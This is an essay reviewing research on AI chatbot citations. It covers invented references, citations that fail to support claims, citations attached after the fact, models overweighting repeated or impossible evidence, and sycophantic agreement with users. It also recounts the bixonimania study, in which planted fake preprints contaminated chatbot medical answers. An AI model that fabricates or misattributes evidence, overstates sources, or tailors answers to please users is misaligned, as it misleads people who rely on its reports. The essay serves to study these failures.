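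In *Testing Our Foundations*, a study of computing education research, Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026) similarly could confirm only 30 of 464 automatically flagged references as invented. At the largest conference in the study, the number of confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

When invented references are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches every invented reference and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of real ones. At İlter's corrected rate, 10,000 published references include 14 invented ones. The detector would flag those and about 100 real ones, so 88 per cent of its alarms would be false. Among 10,000 references that the 2026 models in Topaz and colleagues' test wrote from memory, about 3,530 would be invented. The detector would wrongly flag about 65 of the rest, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be false.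 Laboratory estimates of how often models invent references are therefore much more reliable than estimates of how often invented references appear in journals.

### Whether the source supports the claim

The potassium paper in the chatbot's answer about blood pressure would pass every test so far, because it exists. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, went on to compare cited pages with the sentences that cite them. They gave 14 models a search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, and had each model write a report with links. A program then split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its link and fetched the page. Every pair received three yes-or-no marks:

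- *Link Works* asks whether the page opens.
- *Relevant Content* asks whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence. Another language model judges this from the first 5,000 characters.
- *Fact Check* asks whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. A language model judges this too, and answers no if the page contradicts the facts or leaves them out, or if the judge is unsure.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent of pages were on topic. But the pages supported the claims only 39 per cent (GPT-5 mini) to 77 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. GPT-5.4's links always worked, but the pages supported its claims less than half the time. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees plausible pages about the right subject will therefore think the citations are much more reliable than they are.

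Onweller and colleagues call the last mark "factual accuracy", which is a little misleading because a true sentence fails if its cited page doesn't mention the fact. The marking may also be harsh, since the program applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link may not have been meant to cover. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it.

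They also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools before writing. More searching went with less support:

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and pages stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues think that the models lose track of which page contained which fact. A model with more material may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a long list of sources is not evidence that any particular sentence is well supported.

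Part of the explanation may be how deep research agents divide the work. In a typical design, one component searches, another writes notes on the results, and a third, the orchestrator, turns the notes into a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They tested three open-source systems on 20 questions and measured the percentage of sentences needing a citation that had one supporting them. It was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

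They then traced each failure to the component that caused it by comparing what each component wrote with what it had received. A component might make a statement that its input did not support, use a note that had no citation, omit the citation, or keep only some of the citations it needed. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the failures arose in the orchestrator. Only about three in ten of its failures were unsupported statements. In the rest, the orchestrator's notes supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, 95 per cent of failures were unsupported statements, often an exact statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

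So two systems can have poor citations for different reasons. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent on a larger set of questions. That is a useful gain from one line of instruction, but about three sentences in ten still lack proper support. The tracing is also inexact, since the automatic labels matched human annotators' labels in 76 per cent of cases.

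A citation can also support only part of a claim. The potassium paper found that potassium-rich food lowered blood pressure, but only in young male athletes. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than their sources warrant. To measure it, they picked out a report's main conclusions. One model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for exceptions and counter-evidence. A third model then compared each conclusion with the evidence both had found and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

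The systems tested were newer than those in most of these studies. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion could seriously mislead a reader. Across four sets of questions, 23 to 32 per cent of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 54 per cent from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent from Google's deep research agent. Hardly any conclusions from the commercial systems were entirely invented. As models improved, their errors may therefore have shifted from citing nonexistent papers to overstating real ones, although no study has followed the same measure across generations.

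All three of these studies used language models as judges, but journalists did the judging in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Staff at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. About a third of the answers had serious problems with sourcing. The rate was 72 per cent for Gemini and below 25 per cent for each of the others, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

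The category was broad and included answers that gave no source. But some examples in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) are clear cases of a citation that doesn't support the claim. In May 2025, for example, ChatGPT said Francis was the current pope and cited a source that reported his death and named his successor.

The broadcasters tested the free versions, using answers from May and June 2025, as Search Engine Journal notes. The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and Gizmodo reports that Copilot's sourcing had improved the most by the second round, while Gemini's had not improved. The products have changed a great deal since the second test, so the results are good evidence of what ordinary users were getting in mid-2025 but weak evidence of what they get now.

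### How often human authors misquote

People also cite sources that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked statements in medical writing, mostly journal articles, against their cited sources. Out of some 32,000 statements, an estimated 16.9 per cent misrepresented the source. In 8.0 per cent the error was major, which usually means that the source did not back the statement at all. For example, one article claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

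*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same authors, put the total error rate at 25.4 per cent. The new review's figure is lower because it counts statements, whereas some of the older studies counted references. When the authors applied the new method to the older studies, they got 17.0 per cent. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

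By comparison, the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test failed on 23 per cent of its citations, and the worst commercial model failed on 61 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tests differed. The medical authors were citing papers in their own field, and human readers checked their citations after peer review. The models were citing web pages on all sorts of subjects, and a language model graded their citations, marking them down in uncertain cases. Nobody seems to have given human authors and models the same test on the same questions. My best reading is that models misuse real sources more often than medical authors do, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

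Inventing a reference is different from making a mistake in citing a real paper. Before chatbots, unmatched references mostly came from such mistakes or from gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues could use those years as a baseline.

### What a bad citation shows

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned doctors that the reference numbers in an article might be "no more than the trappings of credibility". When a chatbot invents a reference, its answer appears to be based on evidence, but there is no evidence behind the citation.

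The claim may still be true, as the advice about salt may be. A defender of chatbots might also argue that an invented reference is no evidence about whether the claim is true, because the model writes references by a separate and less reliable process. That defence has a drawback, which can be shown with some hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and attaches bad references to a quarter of the true claims and a quarter of the false ones. Then 20 of the 25 claims with bad references are true, as are 60 of the 75 with good references. Both rates are 80 per cent, so discovering whether a reference is good or bad gives the reader no reason to believe or doubt the claim.

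Now suppose that the chatbot attaches bad references to a quarter of its true claims and to three quarters of its false ones. A claim with a bad reference is then true only 57 per cent of the time, and one with a good reference 92 per cent of the time. Here references are worth having, because their failures are a warning. The defender can't have it both ways. If bad references are no mark against a chatbot's claims, good ones are no mark in their favour. ("Good" here has to mean something short of full support for a true claim, such as that the paper exists and is on the topic. Reading a sound study that supports the claim does give the reader a reason to believe it, whoever pointed her to it.)

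It is unclear which case is closer to the truth, because these studies mostly checked the citations rather than whether the claims were true. There are examples of both. ChatGPT gave one of the EBU's evaluators a link to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040, but neither the article nor the official policy exists. In AI-Q, however, the system's own notes supported most of the sentences with failed citations.

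If authority depends only on being right much more often than the person who asks, a source caught inventing evidence need not lose all its authority. A chatbot that is right about diet 90 per cent of the time is still right 90 per cent of the time after a user discovers that its footnotes are poor. She has lost a reason for confidence that she thought she had, and must rely on the chatbot's record instead. A judge took roughly the opposite view in the case of Jeff Hancock's declaration on deepfakes, reasoning that a source that invents evidence loses its authority altogether.

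Every citation is an answer to what Goldman calls a secondary question, a question about the state of the evidence, and a citation that is fabricated or doesn't support the claim is a wrong answer. A model that gets a quarter of these answers wrong may still be an authority on whether salt raises blood pressure, but it is a poor guide to the research on salt, so it isn't an expert in Goldman's full sense, which requires being good at both.

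Human authors in medicine get about a sixth of their citations wrong, and people still accept that medicine has experts. That is a fair reply to anyone who would disqualify a model over a single bad reference. It is a weaker defense of a system whose citations fail half the time, and it doesn't excuse inventing a source.

Automatic checks will probably change which errors readers see. A link checker removes citations with dead links, the only kind of bad citation that a layperson can detect in a few seconds. If the chatbot had used one, the trial by Halvorsen and Pike might well have disappeared from its answer to the woman, but the potassium paper would have stayed because its link works.

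## Does the model use and weigh the sources it cites?

The vegetable sentence in the woman's answer would pass every check so far, but its citation is post-rationalised rather than faithful, because the model found the trial only after writing the sentence. The fault in the beetroot sentence is that the model never weighed the study behind it.

A post-rationalised citation can mislead a reader even when the paper supports the sentence. Suppose a diet does nothing, and researchers have run twenty trials of it, each with a 5 per cent chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance of at least one favourable trial is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so an adviser who already believes in the diet and looks for a paper to cite will probably find one. If she had read all the trials before making up her mind, she would have seen that nearly all of them found no benefit.

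### Testing whether a source made a difference

The simplest test is to remove the source and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the source was making a difference. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to read, because the model may have used the source and also known the fact from training. (A doctor who has just looked up a dose she already knew would give the same dose without the book.)

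Swapping the source for an altered copy works better. A researcher could change the beetroot paper so that it reports a fall of three points instead of eight. A model that draws on the paper will write "three". If the model still writes "eight" and cites the altered paper, it got the figure from somewhere else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether they could change a model's citation without changing its answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences, pasted them onto the end of a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they pasted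 "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

The citation moved in this way for 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of cited sentences on two sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, 9.1 per cent on a third Wikipedia set, and 2.9 per cent on a set that used other web pages. Even for this one model, the rate varied considerably between question sets.

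Such tests can easily mislead. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the pasted words, 100 per cent of the answers cited that passage, because they had picked passages that the model was already citing. With the pasted words, between 79 and 90 per cent did, so the high figure doesn't show that the pasted words attracted the citations.

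A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can change which passage the model cites, but the model may still have used the article about Ledger the first time. A citation that stays put may also be unfaithful. The one-in-seven figure is therefore better evidence of how loosely citations are attached to answers than of how many are post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan also mention the more charitable reading that citing the cartoon summary might count as following instructions, since the summary does contain the words after the pasting and the model was instructed to answer from the passages.

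Khan and Bhuyan then ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, rewarding it for correct final answers. The agents showed no clear improvement in identifying where they found their answers. On the Wikipedia questions, their rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was distinguishable from chance. On the other web pages, one agent was worse by 3.0 points, which probably wasn't chance. The study could have missed an improvement of less than about seven points, and it gave the agents fixed passages although they had learned to search for their own. Still, the result makes sense, because a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalize the model for citing the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test during training and penalizing the model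 whenever its citation follows the pasted words.

Van Dort and Heuss studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model to another. They found that matching names had a large influence, but that no single part of the network was enough to produce a citation. Restoring one helpful part typically recovered 10 to 30 per cent of the preference for citing, whereas disrupting one particular part removed more than 60 per cent. Citing therefore seems to require several conditions at once.

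Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened and weakened these parts. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. This is good evidence that the model's citing is at least partly separate from its answering, since otherwise it would be hard to change one without changing the other. But the separation isn't complete, because on harder questions that required several documents, the same kind of adjustment also raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 per cent.

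### Scholars who cite papers they have not read

People also cite sources that had no influence on them. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined references to a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 references, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Two people who copy a reference from the paper itself will rarely make the same mistake, so most of those who misprinted it had probably copied it from somebody else's list. The 45 different misprints are 23 per cent of the 196, and Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of people who cite a paper have read it.

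That estimate may be too low, because a physicist can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from a colleague to save typing. But academics are also tempted to finish a paragraph and then look for something to cite, which produces a post-rationalised citation in the sense used here. So this practice distinguishes models from human experts much less than inventing references does. A physicist who cites a paper she hasn't read has normally learned her subject from other papers and from experiments, and can defend her claim without that paper. Whether a model's training gives it anything similar is harder to say, and depends on what models do with the sources they have.

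### An invented disease

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the *Nature* article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* that a medical researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, and her team made up an illness called bixonimania. In early 2024 they uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server to see how easily someone could contaminate the answers of chatbots and AI search. They left plenty of warnings in the papers, including the words "this entire paper is made up" in the results.

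Chatbots soon presented the disease as real. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the answers that *Nature* collected. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named bixonimania, but others were about discoloured eyelids, so people who had never heard of the disease could be told they might have it.

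Retrieval doesn't solve this problem, because the chatbots failed to weigh their sources. A link checker would find that both papers exist, and the chatbots' sentences might well match them. But a reader who had read the whole paper would have seen the warning, and one who hadn't could still have asked why the only evidence for a disease was two preprints from one team.

Human researchers made the same mistake. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, on the website Nurse.org, three researchers at an institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article. The case is therefore poor evidence that experts weigh sources and chatbots don't, and the chatbots involved were those of 2024. But the researchers made the mistake in one article, while a chatbot could repeat it to everyone who asked about sore eyes.

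### Counting a copy as a second report

Weighing sources includes working out how many of them are independent. Suppose two websites report that a juice lowers blood pressure, and each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1 after the first report, or 80 per cent. If the second website investigated independently, the odds become 4 × 4 to 1, or 16 to 1, and the claim is about 94 per cent likely.

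If the second website copied the first, it would have published its report whether or not the claim was true. Its report therefore adds no evidence, and the reader should stay at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Ten independent reports would raise her odds to more than a million to one, while one report and nine copies would leave them at 4 to 1.

Often she can't tell whether the second website copied the first. Suppose there is an even chance that it did, and that an independent report would appear 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent if it were false. The second report would then appear 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 60 per cent if it were false. That favours the claim only 1.5 to 1, which brings her odds to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. Her confidence rises less than half as much as it would if she knew the second report was independent.

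Counting a source twice can also reverse a reader's conclusion. If a reader starts at even odds, a website's report favours a claim 4 to 1, and a health agency's page favours the opposite conclusion 6 to 1, the odds for the claim are 4 to 6, or 40 per cent. If the reader counts the website's report twice, the odds become 16 to 6, or 73 per cent.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found almost exactly this reversal in language models. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables of facts about a fictional person, building or company, so that nothing learned in training could help. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers then named a made-up source for each table and measured how far this shifted the probability of each answer. The models tended to favour government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social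 media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

They next put a government source against social media users and gave the users' version extra support in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
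| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

The effect depended almost entirely on how often the table appeared. If the models had counted sources, the two arrangements with two users would have had the same effect, and showing one user's table twice would have had none. Either kind of repetition was enough to make the models prefer the social media version. A model would be in much the same position if a search returned ten pages that all carried the same press release.

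These models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and a model that could do so might notice that two tables were identical. Telling them to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better, and on one small model it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. Similarly, a statement seems truer to people the second time they hear it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

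### Judging who is reliable

A model needs only a rough idea of credibility to prefer a government office to a stranger on social media. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested finer judgements, using 132 real news sites with reliability scores that combine several independent sets of ratings. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that one of the sites gave a figure, usually a wrong one, and asked it to answer again.

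A model that weighed sites by reliability would move its answer further towards a figure from a more reliable site. If reliability made no difference, the more reliable of two sites would produce the larger change half the time. For all 13 models, it did so 51 or 52 per cent of the time. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both had very little. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards figures that improved their answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

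The models might have misjudged the sites, or judged them well enough but failed to act on those judgements. To find out, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site before reconsidering. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The size of their changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the real scores. Both faults were therefore present to some degree. The models could partly tell which sites to trust, and they used that ability more when told to rate the sites first, but still only partly.

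The test may make models look worse than they are. In 48 per cent of trials the model kept its original answer, which left less room for the site to affect the answer. A site's general reputation is also weak evidence about an obscure number from 1973. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results are of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

Models weigh a source much better when they are given evidence about it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) described to six models a fictional village where two people forecast the river's level each week. A log showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models rated a new forecast as more likely when it came from the better forecaster, with differences of 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100.

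Guan also tested whether this record made the models more likely to believe the two forecasters' explanations of local events, some natural and some spiritual. For instance, a forecaster might attribute a summer fever to goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, the better record added 18 to 30 points to a natural explanation but at most 6 to a spiritual one. Some of that gap arose because the models gave spiritual explanations almost no chance to begin with. But when Guan told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, four of the five still gave the record more weight on natural causes than on spiritual ones.

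Limiting a source in this way is often sensible, because skill at forecasting rivers is little evidence of knowledge about ghosts. Other results look more like the models matching speakers to vocabulary. In an earlier study across 24 countries, people rated meaningless New-Age statements as more credible from a physicist (4.34 on a seven-point scale) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). Most of the models Guan tested found the spiritual leader more credible. When Guan rewrote the statements in the language of physics, most of the models switched to the physicist, although a careful judge would have noticed that the statements were still meaningless.

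### Epistemia

Language models may match patterns where a person would judge. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, use "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea by setting out seven differences between human and machine judgement, including grounding, motivation and causal reasoning, and describes the result as a feeling of knowing "without the labor of judgment".

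Loru and colleagues had six language models classify the home pages of English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. They started with 7,715 sites and were able to collect home pages and get classifications from all six models for 2,286. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed standards. Of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable, the models classified 85 to 97 per cent the same way. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two models classified about a third of these as unreliable. Reliable sites with right-leaning politics were the most likely to be misclassified.

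The result most relevant to epistemia came from giving models only a site's web address. On a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the home page, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. So the models based their verdicts mostly on what they already associated with the site's name, and relatively little on the page.

Judging a source's reliability without opening its pages isn't obviously a fault. A newspaper editor can do the same for her rivals, and we wouldn't call that an illusion of knowledge. When fifty volunteers browsed Italian news sites and scored them on set criteria, their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini 2.0 Flash, following the same steps, recognised every unreliable site, though it also rejected many reliable ones. One of the researchers behind the term writes in Scientific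 American that models often match human answers for reasons that don't resemble human reasoning. That may be true, but these experiments mostly measured the models' answers, not how the models reached them.

Epistemia better describes what can happen to the reader. If a chatbot calls a study "robust" because similar studies are usually described that way, the reader will think somebody has assessed it.

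### Impossible statistics

A source's content can also show that it is unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst supported his estimate with a statistic that could not be right. For example, he might report a share of 75 per cent, based on 2,400 customers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03. A sample of that size should give an interval of roughly 73.3 to 76.7, and an interval as narrow as his would require about eight million customers.

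Given this claim alone and told to review the statistics, the models identified the flaw between 95 and 100 per cent of the time. In the discussion, they mostly did not challenge it. Across all three topics, impossible statistics gave the analyst about 74 per cent as much extra influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that one such interval was suspicious, but still decided to give the analyst significant weight.

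That average hides an important difference between the topics. One of the other flaws, in a marketing experiment, was a p-value lower than the design could produce. (There were 3,432 ways to divide the regions into two groups, so the smallest possible p-value was 1 in 3,432.) No model caught this more than 23 per cent of the time even when it saw the claim alone. Trusting the marketing figure in a discussion was therefore mostly a failure to spot the flaw, not a failure to use what the model could spot. The customer example is the fairer test, and there the analyst's share of the total influence on each model's estimate was as follows:

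| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | No statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 46% | 45% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 65% | 51% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 32B | 44% | 40% | 33% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics. By that standard, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did about right on this topic, and the other three models did not. A stricter standard would give an estimate less credit when it comes with an impossible figure than when it comes with no figure, because the person reporting it has either made a bad mistake or invented it. None of the models met this stricter standard.

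Asking the models to think critically made no real difference, but naming the exact checks to perform had more effect. On an index where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, naming the checks cut GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, and on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Pradhan and Goley say such prompts generally produce blanket scepticism, which fits most of the models but seems too harsh for GPT-5.4. However, only someone who already knows what is wrong can write a checklist that names the flaw.

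### When should a source's identity count?

Paying attention to who is speaking can also be a bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Sol scored the strength of short political arguments from 0 to 1. A national-security argument about AI policy averaged 0.64 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans and 0.36 when it attributed the same words to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. The model seems to have marked the argument down because it didn't sound like CODEPINK. It wasn't simply marking that group down, since a civil-rights argument scored 0.72 and 0.74 under the same two attributions.

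Loi thinks models fail to separate three judgements: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really said it. For example, it is reasonable to doubt that an anti-war group wrote a national-security argument, but that doubt doesn't justify concluding that the argument is weak.

However, he doesn't want models to ignore sources. Who makes a claim can be important evidence when people have to take it on trust, but it adds nothing when they can inspect the claim directly, as with a mathematical proof. Most documents contain both kinds of claim. Readers of the beetroot study can see for themselves that eleven volunteers and no comparison group make weak evidence, whichever university ran it, but they have to trust that the researchers measured the volunteers' blood pressure properly.

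A source's identity can make a finding more credible when the finding goes against the source's interests. If a company that sells beetroot juice published a trial in which the juice did nothing, that would be stronger evidence than the same trial from a rival, because the company had a reason to keep it quiet. Loi wants models to give such results more weight, provided that the company really did publish them and stood to lose by doing so.

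A rule of ignoring the source would be harder to abuse. If a model may discount a claim because of who makes it, its prejudices about groups can be mistaken for judgement. This danger is real, since the models Loru and colleagues tested wrongly rejected right-leaning news sites. Loi responds that a model should base its expectations about a source on the source's documented record, and state them so that others can object. That seems right for claims people can't check, but it depends on the model's stated reasons being its real ones, which Loi does not assume.

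### Weighing done in training

A cardiologist who has read fifty trials on salt doesn't reread them when a patient asks about it, because she formed her opinion by weighing them over the years. A defender of models could say that a model in effect does the same during training. The vegetable sentence would then rest on hundreds of trials the model had already weighed, and the post-rationalised citation would be no worse than the physicist's copied reference.

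There is some evidence that models learn to associate sources with different levels of credibility. Schuster and colleagues' models had learned to prefer public offices to strangers, and Loru and colleagues' models could rate a news site from its address. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text encode expectations about the credibility of news outlets, and that these expectations affect the models' output and can be located inside the network. The study covered only eight outlets, and the expectations were sometimes wrong.

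But knowing which sources are good is not the same as having learned more from them. When a model learns to predict text, a claim on a thousand copied pages gives it a thousand lessons, unless the developer removes the duplicates or favours better sources. Most developers do filter their training text, so some of the weighing may be theirs. The small influence of reliability in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, and the much larger influence of repetition in Schuster and colleagues', give little reason to assume that the rest takes care of itself. (Both tests concerned text in the prompt, though, and training may work differently.)

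An experiment could show whether a small model weighs sources during training. Researchers would invent some medicines and add reports about them to the training text. One medicine would have a single careful trial showing that it works and fifty copies of one careless post claiming that it doesn't. Another would also have a single careful trial showing that it works, but its fifty negative reports would be careful and independent. After training, the researchers would ask the model about each medicine with search turned off. If it answered that the first works and the second doesn't, its training could fairly be called weighing, whereas answering that neither works would suggest that it had only counted the reports on each side.

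Researchers outside the companies can't retrain a commercial chatbot this way, but they can test how it handles a paper it has never seen. They could give it several versions of the beetroot study, changing one thing at a time. Increasing the number of volunteers from eleven to eleven hundred, or adding a comparison group, should make the answer more confident. Supplying the same paper three times should make no difference. If changing the number of volunteers didn't affect the answer, the researchers could ask the model separately how good the study was, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did with news sites. They could then find out whether the model had failed to detect the weakness or had detected it and still written the confident sentence.

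Even a model that had weighed everything in its training data would need to pass this second test, because studies published after training ends can enter its answers only through a search. The model has to weigh those studies as it writes.

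## How a reader can decide whether to believe a cited answer

A reader cannot see whether a model has weighed its sources, and often she couldn't weigh them herself. Goldman's paper on experts is about a novice in this position, who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe but knows too little to settle the question herself. According to Bell, Rico Hauswald calls the version in which the experts are machines the "subject/2-AI" problem. Suppose the woman with raised blood pressure asks two chatbots whether she can replace her table salt with a potassium-based substitute. One answer is yes, with three citations, and the other is no, with four.

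### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A novice can't follow most of an expert's argument, because it consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth she can't judge. But she can watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even though she can't assess the answers. Goldman adds that speed and polish are unreliable signs, since a well-coached witness has both.

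The woman can stage such a debate by pasting each chatbot's answer into the other and asking for objections, for as many rounds as she likes. Speed and polish won't help her choose between them, because every chatbot has both. If one concedes, that is only weak evidence that it was wrong, because models often give up right answers when a user argues for a wrong one. The debate is most useful if it produces a claim she can check. If one answer warns that the substitute is dangerous with certain blood pressure drugs, she can read the name on her own pill bottle and ask a pharmacist. She then has a reason to be careful, even if she hasn't decided which chatbot is the better expert.

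A novice can also ask what other experts think of the two. Degrees and licences are appraisals of this kind, because an institution that knows the subject has tested the holder. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, doubt that this works well for chatbots. Writing about the systems of 2023, they note that GPT-4 had passed legal and medical exams. But they add that a model may be unreliable on subjects its training text barely covers, and that users can't find out which subjects those are. They also describe what Grindrod calls an "epistemic responsibility gap": some expert usually understands an instrument well enough to vouch for it, but nobody understands a large language model that well.

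Not understanding how a chatbot works matters less than it seems to, since doctors can still mark its answers, just as biologists can check AlphaFold2's predictions. Exams pose a more serious problem, because a chatbot's pass is weaker evidence than a person's of skills the exam didn't test. A person who passes a medical exam, for example, has usually also learned to ask which drugs a patient takes.

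To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. (Some of the gap could be innocent, if companies pay to study drugs they already expect to do well.) Evidence of interests is often the easiest for a novice to find, and it matters for the papers a chatbot cites as well as for the chatbot. The woman can look up whether a maker of salt substitutes paid for the trial. She can also test whether the chatbot tends to agree with the user. If its answer is yes when she sounds keen on the substitute and no when she sounds worried, its answers give her no evidence about potassium.

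Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although a novice seems unable to judge one without already knowing the right answers. He replies that anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess now. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working, since there are too many ways to fail for luck to explain it.

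Chatbots quickly build up this kind of record on anything a user can try out, such as a spreadsheet formula. Health advice is harder to check. If the woman drinks beetroot juice for a month and her blood pressure falls by eight points, she won't know whether the juice caused it, because blood pressure can vary by that much anyway. Goldman also suggests that proven experts lend credibility to the people they train. A chatbot's record lends less credibility to its next version, because the new version can fail at problems the old one solved.

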